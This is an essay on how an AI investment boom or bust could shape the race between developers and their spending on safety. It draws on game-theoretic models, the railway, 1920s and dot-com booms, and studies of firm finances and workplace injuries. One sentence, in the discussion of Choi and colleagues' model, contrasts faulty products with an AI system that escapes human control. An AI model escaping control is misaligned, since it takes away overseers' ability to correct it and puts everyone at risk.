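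Suppose the market yields $10 billion in profit each period if the technology is safe, an unsafe technology costs $50 billion in liability, and each firm's technology has a one in five chance of being unsafe. Releasing immediately would lose $2 billion on average in the first period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50). If testing is perfect, two firms acting together would wait.

Competition can change this. If the firms' technologies are similar enough that both are safe with a probability of 72 percent, the result depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps:

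| Early firm's later market share | Expected gain from being first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.72 billion | both wait |
| 70% | $1.44 billion | both wait or both release early |
| 80% | $2.16 billion | both release early |

A firm that releases early gains 72 percent of the profit from the extra market share. Releasing early costs it $2 billion if it does so alone, but only $1 billion if its rival releases too, because they share the market and the liability. When releasing alone would give a firm a 70 percent share, each firm waits if it expects the other to wait and releases if it expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues call the worse outcome, in which both release early, a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Each firm then earns $3.4 billion over both periods, instead of the $4.4 billion it would have earned if both had waited.

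Similar technologies make such a race more likely because a firm with a safe technology is more likely to face a safe rival later, which makes an early lead worth more. If the two firms' risks were unrelated, the chance that both were safe would be only 64 percent, and being first with an 80 percent share would gain a firm $1.92 billion. Waiting would again be possible.

Similarity between firms' technologies can also encourage waiting. If tests are unreliable, a firm can learn about its own technology by watching what happens to its rival's. If the rival causes an accident, the firm can cancel its own release without incurring any liability. Each firm may then hope that the other goes first, so fewer firms release early than would maximise their combined profit.

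A firm can learn this way only from an accident that it can stop and everyone can survive. Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing an unsafe technology prevents further harm. Their model therefore suits a faulty product better than an AI system that escapes human control.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) ask how quickly society should adopt a technology whose dangers it can discover over time. Choi and colleagues summarise Acemoglu and Lensman's answer as gradual adoption along a convex path, which starts slowly and speeds up, for example from 1 percent of the economy to 4 percent and then 9 percent. Choi and colleagues also report Joshua Gans's finding that the case for delay depends on how people learn about the harm and whether they can reverse it.

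Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's price, but uncertainty about harm is a reason to adopt a technology slowly. Much of the harm would fall on people who don't own the shares, so the price reflects only part of it. A boom can therefore bring in money fastest when society has most to gain from waiting. This is an inference from combining the theories, since Acemoglu and Lensman's model covers adoption, not the stock market.

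### Customers who pay for safety

Competition can also encourage spending on safety, at least against everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, which lose money when the model gives bad advice or offends somebody. A safer model reduces these losses, so the businesses will pay more for it, and the supplier gains from safety even if it is not legally liable for accidents.

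In Tsoy's model, the supplier of an AI system may underinvest in safety because it pays for safety training before it negotiates its fees, and those fees bring it only part of the savings. Suppose that three travel agencies use the same chatbot and that the supplier can obtain half of any savings through higher fees. Safety training that costs $400,000 and saves the agencies $1 million in total brings the supplier $500,000, so it goes ahead. Further training would cost another $400,000 and save the agencies $600,000. The group would gain, but the supplier would collect only $300,000, so it does not fund the further training.

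In this model, the businesses that buy AI can also do their own safety training. Competition generally leads them to do more of it than would maximise their combined profit, because a business with fewer costly accidents takes customers from its rivals.

In the model, the accident cost of each use falls in proportion to 1/n^β, where n is the amount of safety data and β measures how easily the AI learns. If β is 0.5, halving the accident rate takes four times as much data. The formula implies that, at the same β, a business whose use of AI doubles should buy about 59 percent more safety data. Accidents per use would fall by about a fifth, but total accidents would still rise because of the extra use.

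Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Customers have reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't give bad legal advice, because bad advice would hurt them. A catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, so no customer has much reason to pay to prevent it.

### What a boom changes

A boom can give each developer more money, allow more developers to compete and make the prize look larger. These changes affect safety differently, and none of the papers combines them into a theory of booms.

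Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about resources applies directly to funding per firm. If a boom gives the same few developers more to spend, each can become safer while AGI arrives sooner. If there are already so many developers that the race is not worth running, the same money increases the danger. A boom may both increase funding and lower the return that investors require. In the simplified example, the split between speed and safety depends only on the ratio of funding to the discount rate, so halving the required return would change it in the same way as doubling every firm's funding.

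In the 2026 model, more firms means more danger, even if the total amount of money stays the same. Danger also rises in Polborn's 2025 model when a boom funds the first serious rival to a dominant developer. If the boom instead funds another entrant to a crowded race for a relatively small prize, developers face less pressure to give up restraint, unless the newcomer cares more about winning than any existing competitor does. The type of entrant also matters in the 2026 model. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more careful.

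If the loss from a catastrophe stays the same, a larger prize usually makes firms take more risk. In the simplified example with two normally funded firms, doubling the prize raises the risk from 22 to 28 percent. In Polborn's formula with two firms and α at 1, doubling the prize from a tenth to a fifth of the loss nearly doubles the pressure, from 0.024 to 0.045. Doubling it from ten to twenty times the loss raises the pressure only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45.

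The gap between winning and losing may matter more for safety than the total value of the technology. A windfall clause is an agreement by developers to share some of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that, before a clear leader emerges, such an agreement can in theory ensure full safety and still leave every firm better off on average. A boom that raised the value of AI equally for all developers would therefore be less dangerous than one that raised only the winner's reward.

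Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, give a reason to doubt that a larger prize always increases risk. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop, and a disaster would permanently end all profits. A firm that expects its rival to improve no further continues as long as

growth rate of profit from further development > yearly risk of disaster

If another year of work would raise profit by 8 percent and the yearly risk of disaster is 5 percent, the firm continues, whether profit would rise from $10 billion to $10.8 billion or from $100 billion to $108 billion. A boom that multiplied all profits by ten would leave the stopping point unchanged, because the firm would have ten times as much to gain from further work and ten times as much to lose in a disaster.

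The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what developers fear losing. If a catastrophe would kill them, a larger prize increases what they could gain without making that loss proportionally worse, so they take more risk. If they care only about their companies' future profits, a larger prize can increase the potential gain and loss in the same proportion, leaving their choice unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a boom could still delay stopping by making investors and managers expect profits to grow faster with each improvement.

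Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm can see at once when its rival stops, neither goes beyond the point where this condition fails. If the news arrives late, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Both may continue until disaster strikes if the news is very slow, or if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. A boom could worsen this problem by funding developers that others know little about, though the paper doesn't analyse that case.

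A larger market can also speed up the release of finished products. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, an immediate release loses $2 billion on average when the market is worth $10 billion per period. If a boom raises that to $15 billion and liability stays at $50 billion, the release gains $2 billion on average (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 50). Both firms then release early even without a race, because early release also maximises their combined profit. The possible harm to everyone else does not change. In Tsoy's model, a larger market instead favours safety against everyday failures, because more use gives businesses a reason to buy more safety data.

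### What a bust would reverse

A bust can undo some of these changes and leave others in place. The simplified example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It assumes that at the height of the boom, the prize is twice the loss from a catastrophe and each developer has four times its baseline funding. The table shows the risk that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives.

| | Six developers | Two developers |
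|---|---|---|
| Height of the boom | 35.6% | 26.3% |
| Funding falls by three-quarters | 35.4% | 28.3% |
| Prize falls by half | 29.2% | 21.0% |
| Both fall | 28.7% | 22.4% |

A loss of funding alone makes the race between two developers more dangerous, although the average wait for AGI rises from about two years to nine. With six developers, the same loss barely changes the risk. A smaller prize reduces the risk in both cases. If four of the six developers fail, the right column applies instead of the left, and the risk falls whatever has happened to funding and the prize.

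The effect sizes come from invented numbers, but the effects of funding and the number of firms go in the same direction as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results. The effect of the prize is less certain, since it would disappear under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions. Polborn's 2025 model also suggests that firm failures could increase recklessness if they turned a crowded race for a small prize into a contest between two firms.

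The effect of the bust therefore depends on its cause. If investors begin to doubt AI's eventual profits, the prize looks smaller and developers have less reason to hurry. If interest rates rise for unrelated reasons, developers may value AGI as highly as before but have less money to pursue it. With few developers, this would slow the race but reduce the share of resources they give to safety. Higher interest rates also raise the discount rate, which would have the same effect.

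A developer's failure also doesn't necessarily destroy its resources. If the survivors hire its staff and buy its chips, fewer developers hold a similar pool of resources. In the simplified example, the risk falls from 26 to 22 percent when four developers become two with the same total funding. UChicago Harris reports that a policy of limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain could have a similar benefit. A developer that closes also gives its rivals clearer evidence that it has stopped than a promise would.

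A bust could still make a surviving developer less careful by leaving it with less to lose. In the example from Choi and colleagues' model, a $50 billion liability discourages early release only if the firm can pay it. If a bust reduces everything the firm owns to $30 billion, that is the most it can lose. Even if the profit from a safe release also drops, from $10 billion to $8 billion, an immediate release now gains $0.4 billion on average (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30). Choi and colleagues don't model bankruptcy, but their formula implies that a developer close to failure may release a technology it would have tested when it was rich.

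## Railways, the 1920s and the dot-com years

The British railway boom of the 1840s, the American stock market boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s all ended in crashes, but the technologies behind them kept spreading. Investment sometimes continued after share prices fell. British railway companies spent over three times as much on construction in 1847 as in 1845, the year their shares peaked. American telecoms companies, which had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, ran out of money much sooner after their shares fell, and several of the largest went bankrupt.

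### A building boom that outlasted the share boom

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line, opened in 1830. By 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and trains were known to work. Investors were unsure how much traffic further lines would attract and had little experience to guide them. Most railway companies had paid dividends only since 1840, as Campbell points out in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012). The oldest line was encouraging, having paid 9 to 10 percent a year since 1835, when long-term government debt paid about 3 percent.

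Campbell's index of established railway shares rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 in August 1845, then fell to 734 by the end of 1850. The index for other large companies was 1,158 in August 1845 and 1,126 at the end of 1850. Including dividends, railway shares returned about 7 percent over the eight years, while shares in the other companies returned 57 percent. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) gives a broader railway index, which peaked at 1,984 and then fell by 66 percent.

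Railway building was more remarkable than the share prices. New lines needed approval from Parliament, which approved 8,590 miles between 1845 and 1847, according to UK Parliament's *Fire and steam*. That was over four times the length of the existing network. The lines approved in 1836 and from 1845 to 1847 were projected to cost about £200 million, more than a third of Britain's annual economic output.

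The table's authorised mileage comes from FRED's *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*. The other figures come from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 90 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 2,202 |
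| 1844 | 810 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,816 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,540 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,295 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 373 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 16 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 7 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 1,918 |

British railway investment in 1847 equalled about 7 percent of the economy. According to Odlyzko, labourers building railways that year outnumbered British Army soldiers by about two to one.

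Spending continued after the crash partly because of how companies sold their shares. Subscribers paid a 10 percent deposit and promised the rest in instalments, which the company could demand as it built the line. Someone who subscribed for a £50 share in the summer of 1845 paid £5 and still owed £45 when prices collapsed. Companies also chose to finish half-built lines for a small return rather than abandon them. Investment did not fall back to its 1845 level until 1850. An AI developer whose backers had promised money in stages could likewise keep building after a crash, as long as those backers could pay.

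### Building to keep rivals out

*The Times* estimated that promoters launched 1,263 railway projects in 1845. Many threatened to take traffic from existing companies, which responded by proposing new lines of their own. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. It may have been best for all the companies if none had expanded, but each was better off expanding once its rivals did.

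One of their examples is the line from London to Southampton. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway was the only company on the 80-mile route. By 1850 a passenger could travel the first 56 miles on the Great Western Railway and the last 32 on the London and South Western. This journey was 8 miles longer, but the Great Western could make up for that by charging less. It had needed to build only a short extension to divert this traffic.

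To measure duplication across the country, Campbell and Turner calculated the shortest route between every pair of stations in the railway timetables of 1843 and 1850. They then removed one stretch of line at a time and recalculated the routes. In 1843, 67 percent of stretches had no substitute, so removing one made the journeys that used it impossible. That share fell to 29 percent by 1850. Where a substitute existed, the typical detour fell from 22 percent of the journey to 6 percent.

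Companies also duplicated their own lines. If only other companies' lines count as competition, the share of established companies' routes with a monopoly fell less, from 85 to 66 percent.

Yearly profit per mile fell from £1,811 in 1843 to £1,231 in 1850, partly because of competition and partly because the new lines ran through less populated districts. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that the York and North Midland company's older lines returned 10.1 percent in 1850, while the lines it added during the boom lost 0.3 percent.

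Even so, Campbell and Turner argue that the managers chose well. They compared the real network of 1850 with a hypothetical one in which the established companies had not expanded and competitors had built the new lines. The established companies would have faced even more competition in the hypothetical network. The companies most exposed to rivals also expanded the most, which fits the idea that they expanded to defend themselves.

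Campbell and Turner add that larger companies earned higher returns in 1850. This is weaker evidence that expansion was profitable, because full-year profit figures exist for only 17 companies, and profitable companies may have found it easier to grow.

The Bank for International Settlements modelled AI investment as a contest in which each firm's spending is sensible given what the others spend, but the total is too high. The railway boom is the closest historical match, and it shows how hard such a contest is to stop. In 1844 a government Railway Board began examining proposals to create an integrated national network. Parliament ignored over a third of the Board's recommendations, and it ceased to exist in July 1845, just before the largest wave of new projects.

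A stronger Board might not have done better. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because hardly anyone in the 1840s understood how economies grow.

### Were railway investors irrational?

Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic could have warned investors. Railways took in about £6 million in 1845. For all the planned lines to earn the profits investors hoped for, revenue had to reach about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. That was more than a tenth of the economy and as much as the government collected in taxes. Earning that much at the 1845 rate of about £2,500 a mile would have taken 24,000 miles of railway, a length the British network reached only in the twentieth century. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million, half of the £30 million that Odlyzko accepts would have satisfied investors in the smaller network that companies built.

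The companies' own forecasts were more modest, at about 7 percent a year on capital. These forecasts proved too high because several moderate errors compounded. Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower, and running the trains took 50 percent of revenue instead of 40. For example, a line might have been expected to cost £100,000, take in £11,700 a year and keep 60 percent of it, for a profit of about £7,000. If it instead cost £150,000, took in £7,600 and kept half, it would have made £3,800, a return of 2.5 percent. Actual railway dividends fell to just under 3 percent of shareholders' paid-in capital.

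Amateurs appear to have supplied little of the capital for new railways, although such mistakes are commonly blamed on amateurs rushing into a boom. Campbell and Turner tested that explanation with the lists of subscribers that new railway companies had to give Parliament. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, contributed 1.2 percent of the capital, working-class subscribers about 0.1 percent, and merchants 30.7 percent. The top 4 percent of subscribers provided half of the money.

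The list for 1846, the height of the boom, includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000, so it cannot show how much smaller investors put in. The lists also leave out anyone who bought shares later from a subscriber. They do show that rich and experienced people took part on a large scale, but that doesn't mean the prices were sensible. Odlyzko names Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill among the investors who misjudged the boom.

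Campbell defends the investors' rationality by comparing railway shares with other shares. For each of 417 weeks, he checked whether railway shares cost more than other shares with similar dividends and risk. They did in 80 weeks. But railway dividends rose from 4.4 percent of paid-in capital in early 1843 to 7.3 percent in July 1847. After Campbell allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, railways were not overpriced in any week. When he allowed for six years of dividend changes, including the later collapse, they were overpriced in 41 weeks.

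Campbell concludes that investors were short-sighted but rational. They predicted the next two years fairly well and, given their expectations, priced railways consistently with other companies.

Calling investors "rational" for seeing two years ahead is generous. If dividends are steady and investors require a 5 percent annual return, the first two years account for only about 9 percent of a share's value, so these investors were guessing about the other 91 percent. Campbell replies that later dividends were hard to predict, because nobody could have foreseen the potato blight of 1845 or the financial crisis of 1847, and the scale of railway promotion became clear only in the autumn of 1845.

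The two sides are partly talking about different dates. Odlyzko says investors could have been certain by mid-1846 that average returns would disappoint, but that the case was less conclusive in mid-1845. So his argument doesn't prove that the peak price was foolish. It is much stronger for 1846, when Parliament had approved thousands of miles more and a widely read survey by the science writer Dionysius Lardner contained the key evidence. Campbell's index was then stable at roughly 1,400, and it later lost almost half its value. From mid-1846, investors had about six months to do the calculation and sell before prices began to fall steadily.

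Investors may have held on because holding on had worked before. A smaller railway boom in the mid-1830s collapsed in 1837, but the lines it paid for went on to earn good profits, and patient shareholders did well. According to Odlyzko, this success misled both investors and critics in the 1840s. People who now use the dot-com crash to predict the course of the AI boom are also relying heavily on the previous boom.

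The investors were right about railways in the long run. Railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905, above the £60 million investors had needed half a century earlier. Mergers had also turned a scattered industry into one with a few very large companies. By the end of 1850, the London and North Western Railway had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England.

### Patents and share prices in the 1920s

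The Dow Jones index of large American industrial companies rose from 64 in August 1921 to 381 in September 1929. Electrical goods, radio, cars and chemicals were growing quickly during these years, and investors had to judge which companies' inventions would prove valuable. By July 1932 the index had fallen to 41, 89 percent below its peak.

In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) examined how the stock market valued companies' patentable inventions from 1910 to 1939. Investors valued these inventions much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s and responded to their quality. Nicholas concludes that innovation was an important cause of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s.

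If investors had been carried away by technology in particular, the value they placed on inventions should have fallen further in the crash than the value they placed on factories and machines. Nicholas found no significant change of this kind. If investors had then seriously undervalued inventions after the crash, high-technology shares should have earned better returns than low-technology ones. Nicholas found that they did not earn significantly better returns for most of the 1930s.

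These comparisons can show that investors priced companies sensibly relative to one another, but not that the market as a whole was priced correctly. If every share cost twice what it should have, a company with good patents would still look correctly priced next to a company without them. Campbell's comparison of railways with other companies has the same limitation, but general overpricing is less likely there because the other companies' prices hardly moved.

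Some evidence suggests that a wider enthusiasm did lift prices in the 1920s. *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s* finds that share prices moved together more than the companies' shared prospects could explain. This excess movement existed before the boom but became significantly stronger during it, as one would expect if a fad or crowd psychology had played a part. Investors may have been good at telling strong inventions from weak ones and still have paid too much for all of them.

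A much larger patent study, *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* by Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, covers over a million patents. Its findings are less favourable to bubbles in general. During bubbles, an invention raised its owner's share price by 40 percent more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices moved little, even though the invention reduced their profits.

Suppose an invention is worth $100 million to its owner and costs a competitor $60 million in lost profits. The two companies' combined value should rise by $40 million. In a bubble, the owner's value might rise by $140 million while the competitor's stays the same. Haddad and colleagues explain this by arguing that investors disagree about which firms will succeed, so each firm's shareholders are the people who believe in it. In an AI boom, a developer falling behind might therefore still raise money easily, which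 would keep more companies in the race.

### Internet companies and optical fibre

The Nasdaq index stood at about 1,000 in the summer of 1995. It reached 5,049 on March 10, 2000, and fell to 1,114 by October 9, 2002, a drop of 78 percent. It didn't return to its peak until 2015. The Nasdaq rose and fell more than British railway shares had, even though the railway boom led to far more construction relative to the size of the economy.

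Investors were unsure which internet companies would ever make a profit, and telecoms companies were unsure how much data people would send. Internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, but executives at WorldCom, one of the largest American telecoms companies, told audiences it was doubling every hundred days. At that rate, traffic would multiply by about 310,000 over five years, compared with about 32 at the actual rate. A company that believed WorldCom's figure could justify laying almost any amount of cable.

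Companies spent on the order of $100 billion on new long-distance fibre networks in the United States, according to Odlyzko. European mobile operators spent a similar sum on licences to use radio frequencies for 3G services. Odlyzko considers the fibre mistake worse than the railway one, because an even simpler calculation would have exposed it.

Telecoms companies paid for much of this with debt. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* names Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks among the large companies that went bankrupt. The British railway companies had also borrowed, but they could demand further instalments from their shareholders after prices fell. Telecoms companies in 2001 had no such right, and they owed interest whether or not anyone used their cables. If AI companies come to rely more on debt, as economists at the Bank for International Settlements expect, a fall in valuations could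 stop their spending as abruptly as it stopped telecoms spending.

The fibre-optic cables remained usable after their owners went bankrupt. Buyers who got them cheaply could sell capacity at low prices because they did not have to earn back the cost of laying them. Railway track also remained useful for decades after its first investors lost their money. AI chips, however, last only about four years. After a five-year slump, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but most of the equipment bought during the boom would be obsolete.

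Some internet companies survived the crash and became far more valuable than they were at the peak. Amazon's shares lost over 90 percent of their value and took about ten years to recover. The company had raised roughly $670 million by selling bonds in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, which helped it through the years when funding was scarce. Pástor and Veronesi had found the peak prices of Amazon and Priceline the hardest to justify, and both later became very large companies.

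Most internet companies with similar prospects disappeared, and anyone who had bought shares in all of them would have lost heavily, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the peak prices were right. The winners were also very hard to pick. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, recount that the venture capital firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in early 1999 and held a stake worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005. Bessemer, another leading firm, declined a chance to meet Google's founders.

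### Technologies that boomed and technologies that did not

Three crashes in three booms are weak evidence that technology booms always end badly. Even if only half of all booms ended in a crash, three booms picked at random would all crash one time in eight. These three are also not a random sample, because they are famous largely because they crashed.

A better approach is to start with a list of technologies and then ask which of them had a bubble. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch did this in their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), which covers 58 major innovations, including some that never had one. They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

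- People are uncertain how anyone will make money from the technology.
- The public can buy shares in "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
- Inexperienced investors enter the market.
- The technology comes with a persuasive story about the future.

A technology can be exciting and uncertain without causing a bubble if only large, diversified companies develop it, rather than pure-play ones. Investors then have no simple way to bet on it, and its prospects barely affect those companies' share prices. For several years this was partly true of AI, since many investors could buy into it only through companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, which also have other large businesses. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gave the public a much more direct way to bet on AI.

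The condition about inexperienced investors fits the British railways less well, because much of the money came from merchants and other wealthy subscribers. Researchers also have to decide after the event whether a story was persuasive and whether a price rise was a bubble, and knowing the outcome can influence both judgements. Fifty-eight cases are much better than three, but still too few to separate the effects of four conditions that often occur together.

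### What easy money does to start-ups

Because there are few episodes to study, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied companies instead. They followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had happened to each by the end of 2010. They compared start-ups funded in busy quarters, when investors were backing many new companies, with those funded in quiet ones.

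| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that sold shares to the public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value of those that did, just before the sale | $376 million | $200 million |
| Their patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups funded in busy quarters were more likely to fail, but the successful ones were worth more and produced more influential inventions. Of every hundred start-ups funded in busy quarters, ten went public, with a total value of about $3.8 billion, compared with thirteen worth about $2.6 billion for quiet quarters. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors backed riskier and more original companies in busy quarters. If investors had only become careless, the successful companies should have been worse too.

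When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out start-ups funded in the dot-com years of 1998 to 2000, the effect on failure shrank by more than half, though it didn't disappear. The effect on the value of successful companies hardly changed. The same investors also behaved differently in busy and quiet times, so the pattern isn't just a result of newcomers arriving in a boom. But the larger successes came mainly from experienced investors. Inexperienced ones had more failures in busy periods without clearly bigger successes.

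Busy periods may simply be times when risky new ideas are plentiful. To separate the effect of money from the effect of ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the fundraising of buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and universities often set one total for private investments, without distinguishing between buyout funds and venture capital. When buyout funds raised a lot of money, venture investors therefore tended to back more start-ups one to two years later, and this increase had little to do with the quality of new ideas. The effects on failure and success were even larger in these periods.

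This is the best evidence from past booms that plentiful money changes what companies attempt, as well as how many there are. It isn't conclusive, because a long spell of optimism or cheap credit could have encouraged both kinds of fund and made entrepreneurs bolder. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a later review by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, also emphasises that booms and busts can affect which companies get funding, and on what terms, regardless of the opportunities available.

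Some economists see this as a reason to welcome booms. Randall Morck argues that stock markets may support prosperity because they encourage bubbles around innovation. Investors lose money, but society keeps the railways, the fibre and the few start-ups that succeed.

That argument assumes that the people harmed by a failure are mostly those who chose to take the risk. This was broadly true of the railway shareholders and of the investors in the 32 percent of start-ups that failed. But if an AI developer's failure could harm everyone, investment that encouraged bolder experiments might do society far more damage than the investors' losses. None of the companies in these past booms was making a product that it feared might cause a catastrophe, so we can't infer from them whether such a company would become more or less careful as investment grew.

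## Evidence from other industries on money and safety

Economists have compared government injury records for airlines, factories and mines with company accounts to measure how safety changes when firms grow richer, poorer or more exposed to shareholders. Accidents tend to be more common at firms that are short of cash, at firms straining to meet investors' forecasts, and at mines whose metal has just risen in price. Safety could therefore suffer in a bust, when cash is short, and also in a boom, when forecasts and prices are high.

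### When cash is short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She had no good data on what they spent on maintenance or training, so she counted accidents, meaning events that killed or seriously injured somebody or badly damaged an aircraft. She then asked whether an airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, predicted its accidents in the following year. (A crash costs money, so profits in the same year would partly reflect the accidents themselves.) Her model was

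expected accidents = number of flights × e^(b × margin + other influences)

where the other influences included the length of flights, the airline's experience and the calendar year. Her basic estimate of b was −0.97. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, therefore had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

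To check whether good managers might account for both higher profits and better safety, Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The effect of profits on safety became larger and more certain.

The estimated effect differed between small and large airlines. For the smallest in the sample, Rose's estimates imply that the same rise in margin cut accidents by roughly 15 to 20 percent. For the largest, she found no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to confirm this difference, but airlines also reported near misses and other hazards, which were far more common. At small airlines, each extra point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reports. Large airlines reported more hazards when they were more profitable. Rose suggests the difference may arise because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American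 regulator, watches them more closely.

Debt has a similar effect in other industries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for the years 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year, and injuries that kept people off work were 6.5 percent higher. Increases in debt did not tend to follow increases in injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

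The link between injuries and cash flow was less robust, and it disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table gives the effect of a change in cash flow equal to 14.6 percent of a firm's assets.

| | Tax holiday of 2004 | Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Oil price swings, 2002–09 |
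|---|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | those with profits held abroad | those with a lot of debt due within a year | oil producers that also owned other businesses |
| Change in cash | gain | loss | gain when oil prices rose |
| Injuries | 8.7% fewer | 11.9% more | 8.4% fewer at the non-oil workplaces |
| Main weakness | less certain when compared within the same industry | injury trends already differed before the crisis | only 19 firms |

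The actual gains and losses in the first two cases were less than a third of that size, so those percentages are scaled up from changes of about 2 to 4 percent. Each test has a different weakness, but the results agree. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also finds that safety for rank-and-file employees gets worse when a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders press it to cut costs.

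Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors. They estimate that each additional injury costs a firm's shareholders about $99,000, with wide uncertainty, so firms that let injuries rise were probably harming their shareholders as well as their workers.

However, the least profitable airlines may not always be the least safe. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target, and each 10 percent of distance from the target was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that accidents decline steadily as profits rise, though Madsen measured profits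 against each airline's own target and studied a later period. His result suggests that airlines are most tempted to cut corners when they can still just reach their target.

### When investors expect a lot

Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found a similar pattern across many industries. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they give the example of eBay, whose share price fell by 22 percent after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 missed analysts' average forecast by one cent a share. Managers who fear such a fall may cut spending or push staff to work faster, and either can cause injuries.

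According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, Caskey and Ozel studied over 35,000 yearly injury records from workplaces at 868 firms, covering 2002 to 2011. They looked at firms that met their earnings forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents, since these were the most likely to have strained to meet it. The injury rate at these firms was about 12 percent higher than at other firms. At the median, about one employee in 24 had a recorded injury in a year, compared with one in 27 at other firms.

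Injuries at the suspect firms were higher where discretionary spending had fallen or output per employee had risen. The link between injuries and forecasts was weaker where managers had a more immediate reason to care about injuries: in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at firms that relied on government contracts, which can depend on a good safety record.

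Later studies mostly found the same pattern. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Qian and colleagues (2023) found injury rates 10 percent higher at firms under attack from short sellers. Private equity buyouts test the reverse, because they take listed firms off the stock market. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting drop in injuries after such buyouts. *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, from the Terry College of Business, puts the drop at 11 to 15 percent. In their 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such drop when the firm had already been private, which suggests that leaving the stock market helped. Buyouts usually add debt, so relief from market pressure may have outweighed the harm from debt. The drop may also reflect the new owners' plans to sell the firm, since a clean safety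 record makes a sale easier.

Attention from investors can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries and were more likely to tie their chief executive's pay to safety. Analysts may improve safety by asking about it, even though the forecasts they publish do harm.

None of these studies compares booms with quiet times, but the constant-growth formula for share prices suggests that managers have more to fear from a small disappointment during a boom, when investors expect fast growth. With a required return of 10 percent, a share loses a third of its price if investors lower their growth forecast from 8 to 7 percent, but only 14 percent if they lower it from 4 to 3 percent.

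### When output becomes more valuable

A boom in demand can make work more dangerous even when there is no forecast to meet. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) examines American mines producing 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. World markets set the prices of these metals, and no single mine can influence them, so a price rise is close to random luck for a mine.

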